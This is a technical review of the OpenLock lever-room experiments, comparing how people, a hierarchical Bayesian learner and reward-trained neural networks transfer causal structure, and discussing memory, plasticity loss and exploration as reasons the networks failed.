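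If Edmonds and colleagues are right that the feedback makes the difference, CE rooms are harder because their failures are harder to interpret. A player in a CE4 room might push A and then B, see both move and find the door still locked. Only the choice of B was wrong, but nothing on the screen shows this. A player who keeps A and tries C or D next has a one in two chance of success, while one who blames A and tries C then B is certain to fail.

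This explanation also fits the lack of a difference with three levers. With random pairs of grey levers, this ambiguous failure happens a third of the time in a CE3 room and half the time in a CE4 room, but never in a CC room.

Another possible explanation is that people tend to keep the beginning of a successful sequence and change the end. This habit would lead them to every remaining solution in a CC room but to none in a CE room. It would slow them down in CE rooms only after the first solution, whereas trouble interpreting failures would also slow them down before it. Comparing CC4 and CE4 solution by solution could therefore help tell the two explanations apart. Another test would be to make the wrong second lever jam visibly in a CE room, which should remove most of the difference if ambiguous feedback is the cause.

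Edmonds and colleagues said in 2018 that their explanation needed further experiments, and in their 2020 paper they again left the question for later work. Edmonds's doctoral thesis, *Learning How and Why* (2021), covers the same experiments and repeats the explanation without a new test.

### Other tests with added parts and altered rules

In the lever rooms, the added part is always another lever that takes an existing role. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) tested children and adults with a different kind of addition. Participants first watched a demonstration of three star-making machines. The experimenters then added an "extra small" slot to each machine and asked for a star smaller than any the participants had seen. Participants next had to make hats of a given size, and finally to make a light bulb bright or dim, which followed the same logic as making a big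 or small hat.

To succeed, a participant had to choose a machine whose output varied and could be controlled. For a small hat, only two of the twelve choices worked: the small and extra-small slots on that machine. The study concludes that children and adults are sensitive to both properties when they decide how to act.

The extra-small slot, the hats and the bulbs are all new in these tasks, so participants have to know how each machine's output depends on the user's choice, not just remember which slot produced which star. Because that dependence stays the same, the tasks resemble new-layout and congruent transfer, and success in them doesn't show how people cope when the rule changes. The participants also learned from a demonstration instead of by exploring.

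Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, did include changed rules. They tested 517 people in AutumnBench, a set of 43 small worlds in which coloured objects on a grid follow hidden rules. People first explored a world for as long as they liked, without a goal or reward, and could reset it. They then took one of three tests in an altered version of the world. In the first two, they had to fill in hidden parts of a scene or plan actions to reach a target arrangement. In the third, the world's rules changed at some point, and people had to report the earliest moment at which it stopped behaving as before.

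People did substantially better in these tests than five leading AI models. To spot a changed rule, they had to know the original rules well enough to predict what should have happened. But AutumnBench participants learn the type of test before they start exploring, so those who faced the third test knew to watch for a change. An OpenLock player who moves from CC3 to CE4 gets no such warning and first has to suspect that the old rule no longer holds.

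## A learner that holds structure as a prior belief

People seem to enter a new lever room with both knowledge of which levers respond and an expectation about how the levers unlock one another. In 2020, Edmonds and colleagues built an artificial learner with a separate part for each. The lower part estimates which actions are likely to move something. The upper part holds beliefs about the structure of the lock, which the learner carries into the next room as its prior. Like the students, the learner met each room once and had 30 attempts in it, whereas the reward-trained networks in the same study went through every room 200 times.

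### Counting what moves

The lower part assumes that causal relations produce visible changes and other relations don't. Whenever an action changes something in the room, the learner credits the lever's colour, its position and the type of action (push or pull).

The learner stores this credit in Dirichlet distributions, which work like tallies. If the colour tally is 9 for grey and 1 for white, the learner predicts that 90% of movements will involve grey levers. The larger the numbers in the tally, the less a new observation changes the proportions.

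The learner keeps a slow tally across all rooms and a fast one for the current room. The fast tally starts as a scaled-down copy of the slow one, with entries between 1 and 10. Suppose the slow tally has reached 90 for grey and 10 for white, and white levers then move ten times in a new room. White's share would rise to only 18% in the slow tally, but to 55% in a fast tally that started at 9 and 1. The learner can therefore adapt to an unusual room without losing what it learned in the others.

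White levers never move in OpenLock, so colour soon becomes a reliable clue. Position is misleading at first, because after one three-lever room the learner has given credit to only three of the seven positions, and it favours them in the next room. Edmonds and colleagues, describing an earlier version of the model, expect this preference to fade as grey levers appear in other positions.

To score an action, the learner multiplies the three clues:

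p(change | action on a lever) ∝ p(change | push or pull) × p(change | position) × p(change | colour)

Suppose the learner assigns 0.9 to grey and 0.1 to white, assigns 0.8 to pushing and 0.2 to pulling, and treats all positions equally. Pushing a grey lever then scores 36 times as high as pulling a white one. The score for a whole attempt is the product of the scores of its actions.

The multiplication treats the clues as independent, so the learner couldn't discover, for example, that grey levers work only on the left. A lever also gets the same credit whether it moves on the first push or the second, so the lower part learns nothing about the difference between CC and CE.

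### Carrying a belief to a room of another size

The upper part starts from three general patterns, which Edmonds and colleagues call atomic schemas: a simple chain, a common cause and a common effect. The learner also keeps a Dirichlet tally for these. After each room, it compares the solutions it found with the atomic schemas and updates the tally in favour of the schemas that resemble those solutions.

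It measures resemblance by graph edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turn one diagram into another. A change might add or remove a component or an arrow between two components.

An atomic schema has no fixed number of levers, so the learner also needs schemas of the right size for the room, which Edmonds and colleagues call abstract schemas. It lists the possible structures using the number of actions in an attempt (three) and the number of solutions to look for. Two solutions, for example, can share their first lever (CC) or their second (CE), use the same two levers in opposite orders, or have no lever in common. The second lever of one can also be the first lever of the other.

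The learner then spreads its belief in each atomic schema, gᴹ, over the abstract schemas, gᴬ. The supplement by Edmonds and colleagues gives the rule:

p(gᴬ | gᴹ) = exp(−D(gᴬ, gᴹ)) / Z

D is the edit distance, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each additional edit divides an abstract schema's share by about 2.7. CC4 therefore gets a large share of the belief in CC, and CE4 gets a smaller one. To find its total belief in an abstract schema, the learner adds up the shares from all the atomic schemas:

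p(gᴬ) = Σ p(gᴬ | gᴹ) p(gᴹ)

This step makes congruent transfer possible. The 2019 version had no atomic schemas and kept its tally directly over structures with two solutions. It could use that tally in any three-lever room, whatever the layout, but not in a four-lever room, which has three solutions.

### From a schema to a push

An abstract schema still doesn't specify which lever has which role. The learner therefore lists the possible assignments of levers to roles, the instantiated schemas (gᴵ), and divides its belief in each abstract schema equally among the assignments that fit:

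p(gᴵ | do(q)) = Σ p(gᴵ | gᴬ, do(q)) p(gᴬ)

Here q is the set of solutions found so far, and "do" means that the learner produced them by its own actions. An assignment that lacks one of these solutions gets zero belief. The learner divides the belief in each remaining assignment equally among the attempts that would open the door under that assignment, and then among the actions in those attempts that are still possible after the moves already made.

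Finally, the learner combines the two parts:

p(next action and its effect) ∝ (lower part: how likely it is to change something) × (upper part: how likely it is to belong to a solution)

The learner considers only actions from attempts that would end with the door open. The same push can appear in several hypotheses about what it will do, so the learner adds up the probabilities of those hypotheses and takes the action with the highest total. It gives no extra weight to a push that would reveal more about the room.

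The learner also deletes hypotheses that fail. If a lever doesn't move when pushed first, the learner discards every attempt that begins with that push, and every assignment that includes such an attempt. If two levers move but the door stays locked, it discards only that pair in that order and the assignments that contain it.

### One room by hand

A simplified example shows how the learner transfers its belief from CC3 to a four-lever room. The starting tallies and edit distances are illustrative, not those of Edmonds and colleagues. The example assumes that the lower part has already learned to push grey levers, and that CC4 and CE4 are the only abstract schemas.

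The atomic tally starts at 1 for each of the three schemas, so the learner gives each a probability of 1/3. If each CC3 room adds 1 to the entry for CC, the tally after six rooms is 1 for the chain, 7 for CC and 1 for CE. The learner then gives CC a probability of 7/9, or about 0.78.

A fourth grey lever now appears. Apart from the door, the atomic CC has one lever with arrows to two others. Turning it into CC4 takes two edits: adding a lever and adding an arrow. Turning it into CE4 takes four: removing one arrow, adding a lever, and adding two arrows that point to the shared lever.

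| Atomic schema | Belief after training | Edits to CC4 | Edits to CE4 | Share for CC4 | Share for CE4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.11 | 4 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| CC | 0.78 | 2 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| CE | 0.11 | 4 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

Multiplying each belief by its share for CC4 and adding the results gives CC4 a probability of about 0.75. An untrained learner would assign it 0.5. Even a learner certain of CC would assign it only 0.88, because the edit-distance step always gives the other structure some probability.

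With four levers, A, B, C and D, there are four ways to assign the roles in CC4 and four in CE4, depending on which lever is shared. The attempt "A, B, door" appears in two of these eight assignments, CC4 with A shared and CE4 with B shared. Every other ordered pair of levers also appears once in each structure, so each of the twelve pairs has probability 1/12. The learner's belief in CC therefore doesn't affect its choice of first attempt.

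Suppose "A then B" opens the door. Only those two assignments remain possible, with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The learner gives 0.25 each to "A then C" and "A then D", and only 0.08 each to "C then B" and "D then B". It tries "A then C". In a CC4 room this works, and "A then D" completes the set. In a CE4 room both levers move but the door stays locked. The learner rules out CC4 with A as the shared lever, which leaves only CE4, and it finishes with "C then B" and "D then B". The wrong prior adds one failed attempt, as it would for an ideal player.

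The learner does worse than an ideal player if its first attempt fails. Suppose A and B both move and the door stays locked. An ideal player would rule out CC4 immediately. The learner uses the fact that the attempt failed but not the fact that A moved, so its deletion rule removes just one CC4 assignment and one CE4 assignment. The formulas then divide the belief in each schema among its three remaining assignments, and CC4 stays at 0.75.

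This may explain why the learner, like people, found CE4 harder than CC4. A failed first push in a CC4 room removes three of the twelve pairs, while most failures in a CE4 room remove only one. A learner that knows nothing about structure, tries grey pairs at random and removes pairs in this way after each failure needs an average of 5.85 attempts to clear a CC4 room and 8.45 to clear a CE4 room. This supports Edmonds and colleagues' suggestion that the difference in difficulty comes from the feedback.

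### Forty agents in each condition

Edmonds and colleagues ran 40 copies of the learner in each of the six conditions. The copies differ because each draws its probabilities at random from the Dirichlet distributions. In CE4, the copies did better after congruent training (t(79) = 3.0, p = 0.004). In CC4, the two training groups performed almost equally (t(79) = 0.63, p = 0.44). The CC4 figures don't quite match, because a t of 0.63 corresponds to a p of about 0.53, but the difference is far from significant with either p-value.

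The conversion used for the human results puts these gaps in standard deviations:

| Test room | People | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| CC4 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| CE4 | 0.95 | 0.67 |

Each column uses the spread of its own group, so the comparison is rough. The learner reproduced the larger of the two human gaps but not the smaller. The 2020 paper's abstract describes the learner's performance trends as similar to those of human learners. This is fair for CE4 and for the order of difficulty, but not for transfer to CC4.

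However, the lack of a gap in CC4 is weak evidence that the agents really differ from people. If the small difference favoured the congruent agents, its 95% confidence interval extends to almost 0.6 standard deviations, about the size of the human gap. Reliably detecting a gap of 0.14 standard deviations would take roughly 800 agents per group. Edmonds and colleagues chose 40 to match the number of students, but they could have simulated more.

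In 2019, Edmonds and colleagues ran 80 agents on each structure in the three-lever rooms and found that the agents needed slightly more attempts than people but finished more often. All 80 CC agents and 73 of the 80 CE agents completed all their rooms, compared with 56 of the 80 people in each group.

The agents found the first solution faster with practice. In CC rooms they improved significantly after the first room (t(79) = 8.09, p < 0.001) and the second (t(79) = 4.04, p < 0.001), and in CE rooms after the first (t(72) = 6.23, p < 0.001). People also became significantly faster at finding the second solution after their first room, but the agents did not.

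Knowledge of structure helps mainly with the second solution, so most of the agents' visible improvement in these rooms probably came from the lower part.

### Switching off one part

Edmonds and colleagues tested what each part contributes by running the learner with one part disabled. They set that part's probability to 1 for every action, so only the other part affected the learner's choices.

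Agents without the upper part followed similar trends but needed more attempts. Their training made no significant difference in CC4 (t(79) = 0.8, p = 0.42) or CE4 (t(79) = 0.8, p = 0.43), so the structure beliefs must be responsible for the gap in the full learner.

Without the lower part, those beliefs helped the agents little. A learner that knows the room is CC4, and that only the four grey levers matter, has four possible assignments to consider. The number rises to 140 if any of the seven levers might be active, and to 2,240 if each active lever might also need either a push or a pull. The agents had to try many versions of the correct structure before one worked, and their performance in the CC4 baseline improved slightly over the rooms but remained poor.

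These agents also benefited most from CC3 training, even when the test room was CE4. Edmonds and colleagues suggest that a CC strategy helps such an agent find its first CE solution sooner, and that the agent then needs to consider only structures containing that solution. The researchers had not expected this result and left it for future work. They report no significance test for it, so it may be partly due to chance.

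The full learner's advantage from congruent training in CE4 depended on both parts. A belief about roles doesn't reduce the number of attempts a learner needs until it has some idea which objects could fill those roles.

### What the learner has to be given

The upper part, which Edmonds and colleagues describe as learning abstract structure, learns by choosing from a list. The programmers supply the chain, the common cause and the common effect, and the program enumerates every structure of the right size and every way to assign levers to it. Training changes the probability the learner assigns to each candidate but can't add new candidates.

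In lever rooms, the learner can handle a new layout, an extra lever or a reversed structure because each is already among its hypotheses. It would fail on a lock that opened only after a delay. Its lower part links an action to the changes that immediately follow, and Edmonds and colleagues note that this part does not directly account for delayed effects.

Enumeration also quickly becomes impractical. There are about 1.2 million ways to choose three solutions from the 196 possible lever sequences. If each solution involved three levers instead of two, there would be about 3.4 billion. Most of these sets have no neat structure, but a program that considers every possibility still has to process them.

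The learner also assumes that the room is deterministic, meaning that the same sequence always has the same result, so it permanently deletes a hypothesis after a single failure. Suppose that each action had a 5% chance of failing at random. The three solutions of a four-lever room take nine actions in total, so there would be a 37% chance of at least one failure on the learner's first try of the correct sequences. The learner would then delete a true solution, along with the correct assignment that contains it. A version that tolerated random failures would lower its belief in a hypothesis after a failure instead of deleting it, but it would take longer to abandon a wrong one.

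The lower part succeeds largely because of colour. If all seven levers were grey, practice in earlier rooms would teach the learner to push levers but not which ones, so it would have to find the active levers from scratch each time. In a 2019 poster, Edmonds and colleagues ask what would happen if new colours gave further clues, if levers had to be rotated, or if they sometimes failed to work. The fast tally might handle a new colour, but the 2020 experiments don't test this.

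### Learning the prior itself

The learner belongs to a family of models that treat causal knowledge as a hierarchy. In *Theory-based causal induction*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2009) put an abstract theory at the top. This theory specifies what kinds of things exist, which of them can affect which, and how. It generates possible causal structures, and the learner uses data to choose among them.

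An ordinary Bayesian model starts with a prior over structures, while a hierarchical model learns that prior from experience. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) explains that a hierarchical model treats the structure of each system as a draw from a higher-level distribution and infers that distribution from experience. In the lever rooms, the model learns the prior by keeping a tally over atomic schemas.

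Kemp, Goodman and Tenenbaum's *Learning to Learn Causal Models* (2010) uses a hierarchy of this kind to explain how experience with some objects speeds up learning about others. The model sorts objects into categories and learns each category's causal powers, so it can assign a new object to a category after only a few observations. In four experiments, people also learned quickly about new objects, and the model fitted their judgements better than the alternatives the researchers tried. Unlike the lever-room schemas, which concern the order in which objects act, the model's schemas concern types of object.

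A hierarchical learner can become confident about the general pattern while still knowing little about the particular case. Goodman and colleagues called this the "blessing of abstraction" in 2011. Suppose the evidence from one room favours CC over CE by three to one, which leaves a 25% chance of error. If the learner knows that six rooms share a structure and each provides evidence of this strength, the combined odds are 729 to one. The learner is then almost certain that the seventh room will be CC, although it does not know which lever comes first there.

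The benefit depends on how similar the learner expects the rooms to be. The Dirichlet tally treats each room as a separate draw, so it allows for a mixture of CC and CE rooms. In the example above, six CC3 rooms raised the belief in CC only to 0.78. If the tally had started at 0.1 for each schema instead of 1, the same rooms would have raised it to 0.97. The starting values are an assumption about how much one room reveals about the next. A fuller hierarchical model would also learn from the rooms how uniform they are, a belief called an overhypothesis.

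### Generating structures instead of listing them

Edmonds and colleagues proposed replacing the fixed list with a process that generates hypotheses as the learner needs them. They pointed to *Formalizing Neurath's ship* by Bramley and colleagues (2017), in which the learner uses Gibbs sampling to revise a single causal diagram one piece at a time, so it never has to store all the alternatives. Edmonds and colleagues added that existing causal knowledge should guide the revisions, since otherwise the learner could waste time on implausible structures.

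*Language and Experience* (2025) generates whole theories of a game as short programs. The model samples each program's object types, rules for what happens when two types interact, and conditions for winning and losing. It can then run the program and check how well the simulated events match those in the actual game. A program can describe a combination of rules that nobody listed in advance, but only in terms the programming language provides.

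This model also learns from advice, using a language model, LLaMA-3.1-70B, to estimate how likely a speaker would be to give that advice if a given theory were true. Someone who thought a lever room was CC would be more likely to say "keep the first lever and change the second", so this advice would raise the probability the model assigns to CC. The language model is used to weigh the theories, which come from sampling.

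*Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors* (2025) uses a language model more directly. An algorithm first draws a causal diagram from data, and the language model then revises the diagram's arrows within a limited number of queries. The method keeps a running count of the answers as new batches of data arrive, much as the lever-room learner keeps tallies. Where two variables seem to share an unmeasured cause, the language model can suggest what that cause might be, which adds a component that was not in the data.

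*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) addresses a related problem in language-model agents called "hypothesis-space restructuring", which means changing the set of explanations under consideration. The lever-room learner can only shift belief among the explanations it was given. If its programmers had left out common effects at every level, it could not have discovered them from any amount of evidence in CE rooms.

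## Why networks trained by reward failed to carry the rule over

Edmonds and colleagues gave their Bayesian learner a list of possible structures before it entered its first room. They compared it with neural networks that had no such list and learned only from reward. Some of these networks became good at the rooms they practised in, but most did worse in four-lever rooms after three-lever practice than without it.

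These experiments are now dated, because they used algorithms from 2015 to 2017 and small networks with no memory of earlier attempts. Edmonds and colleagues concluded that such networks cannot form the abstraction that people form, but the results also fit several other conclusions.

### How a network learns from reward

The networks received the state of the room as a string of 16 zeros and ones, not as a picture. Seven digits showed whether each lever was pushed or pulled, seven showed whether each was grey or white, one represented the lock and one the door. The networks chose among 15 actions: pushing or pulling any of the seven levers, or pushing the door.

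A value network estimates how much reward will follow from each action. In the simplest reward scheme of 2018, unlocking the door earned 10 points and opening it earned 50, and each step of delay reduced a reward's value by a fifth. The correct second push is worth 10 + 0.8 × 50 = 50 points, and the correct first push is worth 0.8 × 50 = 40. The network starts with arbitrary estimates. After each action, training moves the estimate for that action towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. DQN (deep Q-network) and its variants learn this way, and also store past actions in a buffer and train on them repeatedly.

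A policy network gives each action a probability instead. Training raises the probability of actions that lead to more reward than expected and lowers it for those that lead to less. A2C, TRPO and PPO are policy methods. TRPO and PPO also limit how far a single update can change the probabilities.

Both kinds of network get almost no useful feedback at first. An agent that picks all three actions at random opens the door of a four-lever room about once in 1,125 attempts, because only three of the 15 × 15 × 15 possible sequences work.

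### The first network, in 2018

In their first study, Edmonds and colleagues used DDQN, a version of DQN that chooses an action with one estimate and evaluates it with another to avoid overestimating rewards. People went through the rooms only once, but DDQN learned almost nothing from a single pass. The researchers therefore gave it 300 attempts per room, with 100 passes through the three-lever rooms and then 10 through the four-lever rooms.

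In the baseline condition, DDQN found all three solutions at times, but its successful attempts became rarer as training went on. The transfer results show how often it carried out a solution in the four-lever rooms:

| Training | Successful attempts in CC4 | Successful attempts in CE4 |
|---|---|---|
| CC3 | about 30% | 16% |
| CE3 | about 30% | 42% |

Edmonds and colleagues concluded that the network had formed no useful abstraction, mainly because its baseline performance declined. Yet the table shows a congruent-incongruent gap of 26 percentage points in CE4 and none in CC4. The Bayesian learner later showed the same pattern, with no significant gap in CC4, and the researchers took its clear gap in CE4 as a sign of structure.

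The evidence for structure in DDQN is still weak. The percentages measure how often the agent repeated a solution it had already found, and the paper gives no measure of variation between runs. A few sequences from the CE3 rooms may also have worked in the CE4 layouts by chance.

### Six algorithms in 2020

Two years later, Edmonds and colleagues tested six more algorithms under more generous conditions. The agents had up to 700 attempts per room. They went through the six three-lever rooms 200 times, then the five four-lever rooms 200 times. Baseline agents trained only in the four-lever rooms.

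The most successful scheme overall rewarded the agent only for solutions it had not yet found in that room. DDQN had learned essentially nothing from this reward in 2018. It trained repeatedly on stored actions, and the same action from the same input could earn a reward once and nothing the next time.

With the unique-solution reward, Edmonds and colleagues report these average numbers of attempts at the end of training, where 700 means that an agent never found every solution in time:

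| Algorithm | CC4 from scratch | CC4 after CC3 | CE4 from scratch | CE4 after CE3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 696.47 | 698.52 | 697.64 | 694.01 |
| DQN with prioritised replay | 690.93 | 699.92 | 700.00 | 697.56 |
| A2C | 27.23 | 30.27 | 30.05 | 657.16 |
| TRPO | 6.59 | 658.45 | 36.15 | 510.60 |
| PPO | 8.75 | 77.46 | 121.14 | 700.00 |
| MAML | 610.8 | 510.8 | 363.9 | 401.9 |

With prioritised replay, DQN trains more often on the stored actions it can learn most from. MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning) searches for starting weights that let a network learn a new task in a few updates. Unlike the other transfer agents, MAML had the advantage of training on both three-lever and four-lever rooms, but it mastered neither CC4 nor CE4.

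TRPO's result in CC4 is the most striking. Without earlier training, it cleared these rooms in fewer than seven attempts. After training on CC3, which should have been ideal preparation, it still usually failed at the end of its 200 passes.

### What the scores can and cannot show

Edmonds and colleagues concluded from results like these that the algorithms "cannot capture the correct abstractions" for transfer. The transfer test is uninformative for the two DQN versions because they had learned almost nothing to transfer, averaging at least 669 attempts in the three-lever rooms under every reward scheme.

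The task is also a poor fit for value networks. Even with perfect estimates for a CC4 room, such a network would choose the same highest-valued actions in every attempt and repeat one solution, unless a random action led it to another. With 5% random actions, the final setting in these experiments, it would need about 500 attempts on average to find the other two solutions if nothing else changed.

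The results for the policy networks depend heavily on the reward. In one scheme, Edmonds and colleagues added a penalty for trying to move a lever that stayed put. With this penalty, PPO needed 7.09 attempts in CC4 when trained from scratch and 7.32 after CC3 training, so the earlier training barely slowed it. TRPO did badly with the same reward even from scratch (283.51 attempts) and failed completely after CC3 training (700.00).

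Even PPO's larger loss under the unique-solution reward may come from a single run. The researchers ran each experiment ten times. If one run got stuck at 700 attempts and the other nine averaged 8.3, the overall average would be about 77, the score in the table. Those nine runs would have done slightly better than the average PPO agent trained from scratch. Without the individual scores, we can't tell whether this happened or every run had a moderate loss.

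The evidence on A2C is inconsistent. The main paper describes A2C's transfer to CC4 as the only positive transfer among the networks. The supplement's summary gives 30.27 attempts after training, slightly worse than the 27.23 from scratch, but a more detailed table there gives 24.68, slightly better. Both differences are too small to mean much. A2C improved much more, from 490.77 attempts to 59.55, when it was also rewarded for partial solutions.

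The drop in performance is more consistent in CE4. A2C, TRPO and PPO all did worse there after CE3 training under every reward scheme with which any of them had learned CE4 reasonably well from scratch.

But these comparisons all concern congruent transfer. Edmonds and colleagues list 1,800 runs, from five algorithms, six reward schemes, six conditions and ten repetitions. The six conditions are four structures learned from scratch and two transfers, CC3 to CC4 and CE3 to CE4. The tables therefore have no results for the incongruent transfers, CC3 to CE4 and CE3 to CC4, so readers cannot use them to calculate the gap between congruent and incongruent transfer.

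A network that had learned nothing useful about structure should at worst have gained nothing from congruent practice on CC3. But TRPO went from 7 attempts to 658, so something must have actively prevented it from learning.

### A network that forgets every attempt

The policy networks chose each action from the current 16 inputs alone. Each attempt began with all the levers in the pulled position and the door locked, so the starting input was the same however many attempts the agent had already made in that room. A person who had just found that the left lever was stuck could try another one, but the network had no record of the failure apart from any changes training had made to its weights.

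The weights probably changed too slowly to serve as a record of attempts within a room. Edmonds and colleagues trained in batches of 2,048. If each item in a batch was one action, a batch covered about 680 attempts. At that rate, an agent that cleared a room in seven attempts would usually have left before the next update.

This hardly mattered in a familiar room, because the positions of the grey levers usually identified the room and the network could learn what to do in each one separately. For the six CC3 rooms, it needed to store suitable actions for only 24 situations, four in each room: the start, the position after the correct first push, and the two positions in which the door is unlocked.

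The best scores look like those of a network that has memorised the solutions to each room but doesn't remember which ones it has already found. If it picks a solution at random each time, it needs an average of 2 × (1 + 1/2) = 3 attempts to find both solutions in a three-lever room, and 3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 5.5 to find all three in a four-lever room. TRPO trained from scratch scored 3.79 in CC3 and 6.59 in CC4, and no score in any of the tables is below these averages. An agent that remembered its successes would need only two attempts in a familiar three-lever room and three in a familiar four-lever room.

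In an unfamiliar room, the colours show which levers are active but not which one has to go first. With fixed weights and no memory, the network can do no better than spread its choices evenly over the 12 ordered pairs of grey levers. It then needs 22 attempts on average, the same as the forgetful player without a schema. This number is the same for CC4 and CE4, and a correct schema doesn't reduce it, because using the schema requires working out each lever's role and remembering it until the next attempt.

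An agent with good structural knowledge might still adjust its weights faster over many passes. But the tables show only the end of training, by which time an agent could have memorised all five test rooms. PPO's good score after CC3 training (7.32) and its poor score with another reward (77.46) therefore don't prove whether it had learned the rule in either case.

Edmonds and colleagues recognised the problem in 2018 and gave DDQN the number of solutions it had found as an extra input, but this made no difference. The number was a weak substitute for memory, because the agent couldn't tell from it which solutions it had found or which pairs had failed. The team suggested recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, as future work. Later researchers trained networks with memory on many tasks, and such networks can adapt to a new task without changing their weights.

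The lack of memory explains why congruent practice helped so little, but it can't explain most of the harm. The agents trained from scratch had no memory either, yet TRPO still learned CC4 almost perfectly that way. A network that retained nothing from CC3 except to push grey levers should have managed about 22 attempts.

### When training makes a network harder to train

The transfer agents also differed from the baseline agents in starting the four-lever rooms with previously trained weights. Fine-tuning, which means training an already trained network further on a new task, can fail even when the old and new tasks have the same structure.

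Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained an image-recognition network on half of a set of images and then on the whole set, and compared it with a new network trained on the whole set from the start. Both halves came from the same source, so there was no new rule to learn, but the network trained in two stages did worse on images it had not seen. For a small network with the same type of units (tanh) and the same training method (Adam) as the 2020 lever networks, accuracy was 39.4% when trained from the start and 36.1% when trained in two stages on one image set, and 76.7% and 69.4% on another.

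Ash and Adams also found that earlier training on a related set often helped when the new data were scarce and hurt when they were plentiful. The lever networks' two hundred passes through five small rooms are plentiful data. But in Ash and Adams's experiments, the previously trained networks did worse on new images while still learning their training images perfectly, whereas the lever networks failed in the rooms where they were training.

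Researchers call the more general problem loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) distinguishes a failure to fit new training data from a failure to generalise to unseen inputs. Only a failure to fit would directly explain the lever scores. According to *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024), earlier studies often saw such failures in small networks after long training. The lever networks, with their two layers of 128 units, match that description well.

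*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) found that standard networks given one new task after another gradually got worse at learning, until they learned no better than a shallow network. This happened in both image recognition and reinforcement learning.

A related problem in reinforcement learning is primacy bias, in which an agent fits its earliest experiences so closely that it can't make good use of later ones. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues demonstrated this in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), using a simulated four-legged runner. They let the agent collect 100 data points, updated it 100,000 times on them and then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million further steps.

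In a second experiment, a new network learned quickly from the data that a badly performing agent had collected, so the data had been good enough and the old network had failed to learn from them. The agents in this experiment trained repeatedly on stored data, as DQN does. TRPO, PPO and A2C normally learn from fresh attempts, so excessive replay of early data can't be the reason for their losses.

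Juliani and Ash (2024) found in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* that PPO can lose plasticity without replay. Their agents collected blue jewels and avoided red ones in 100 small mazes, then repeatedly moved to 100 new mazes drawn from the same distribution. Agents that kept their weights did increasingly worse than agents that started each round afresh. This result closely parallels the lever rooms because the rule about jewels never changed and the mazes differed only in layout.

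Juliani and Ash reduced the problem by penalising large weights or by keeping the weights near their starting values. Edmonds and colleagues already penalised large weights in their 2020 networks, which may have helped somewhat but didn't prevent the losses.

### The earlier task matters too

A general loss of the ability to learn during training can't fully explain every failure. Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2024), in *Reset & Distill*, trained a simulated robot arm on a series of tasks. PPO and another algorithm, SAC, easily learned from scratch to push an object past a wall. After learning to sweep an object into a hole, both failed completely at the pushing task, but they then did much better at a third task, closing a window. If the networks had lost their general ability to learn, the third task should have been at least as hard.

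Four remedies for plasticity loss did not restore performance on the pushing task. In 780 two-task experiments, Ahn and colleagues found that the harm depended on the two tasks, their order and the learning algorithm. The harm was usually greater with PPO than with SAC.

A2C's results in the lever rooms also suggest that what a network learns matters, not only how much it trains. A2C learned CC3 and CE3 about equally well, with 12.36 and 14.97 attempts, after the same number of passes through each. Its performance then held roughly steady in CC4 but collapsed in CE4. Wear alone does not easily explain this difference, since the amount of training was equal. However, CE4 is the harder structure, so it may expose the same damage more.

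A network may also stop learning because it no longer tries anything new. Suppose that after CC3 training a policy network pushes the same lever first in 99.9% of its attempts, and that this is the wrong lever to push first in the new room. It will try a different first action about once in 1,000 attempts, and even then the rest of the sequence has to be right to earn a reward. Without rewards to learn from, the network can stay stuck even if its weights can still change.

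The policy networks' scores in CC4 fit this explanation. TRPO had mastered the CC3 rooms best, followed by PPO and A2C, and the order was reversed in CC4. But three algorithms are too few to establish a pattern, and the order in CE4 was different.

Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, developed a way to separate this problem from a loss of plasticity. They freeze the trained part of the network and add two identical copies of a new part, one of which can learn while the other stays frozen:

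new output = old part + trainable copy − frozen copy

The two copies cancel at first, so the agent behaves exactly as before but has fresh weights to learn with. In the video game *Phoenix*, the fresh weights doubled the final score of an agent that had stopped improving. In *Assault*, they made no difference. The agent had reached a stage that required an action it had not needed before, and the researchers concluded that it was failing to explore.

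### The current view of plasticity loss

Researchers still disagree about what makes networks lose plasticity. *AltNet* (2025) says the precise cause is unknown and considers a network to have lost plasticity if further training improves it less effectively than it would improve a new network. By this definition, TRPO had lost plasticity for CC4, but that doesn't explain why it failed.

Two studies emphasise different mechanisms for loss of plasticity in reinforcement learning. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) identifies two causes and concentrates on one, weakening gradients, which are the signals that determine how training changes the weights. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, link loss of plasticity in PPO to gradients that become too large.

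Grieco and colleagues studied robots that choose from a continuous range of movements and explore by adding random variation, with standard deviation σ, to each one. As a robot becomes more certain, σ shrinks. Under fairly mild assumptions, the average gradient then grows at least in proportion to 1/σ, and the sharpest curvature of the training objective grows at least in proportion to 1/σ². Updates that were once safe can therefore become unstable.

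If they are right, the same overconfidence may cause both a lack of exploration and a loss of plasticity. Their proof doesn't cover the lever networks, which chose among 15 separate actions, but it is a reason not to assume that a failed network has only one problem.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The lever-room experiment could be repeated with copies of the same trained networks. One set would train on CC3, another on CE3 and a third on unrelated rooms, and copies from each set would enter both CC4 and CE4. The experimenter would record performance from the first attempt onwards, along with the score of every run. The explanations make different predictions:

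| Explanation | Effect of earlier training | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong schema | Mainly incongruent training harms | Evidence that the structure has changed |
| General loss of plasticity | All three kinds of training harm | New trainable weights |
| Too little exploration | Harm depends on which actions became habits | Examples of successful attempts |
| No memory | No kind of training teaches the network to identify roles | A record of earlier attempts |

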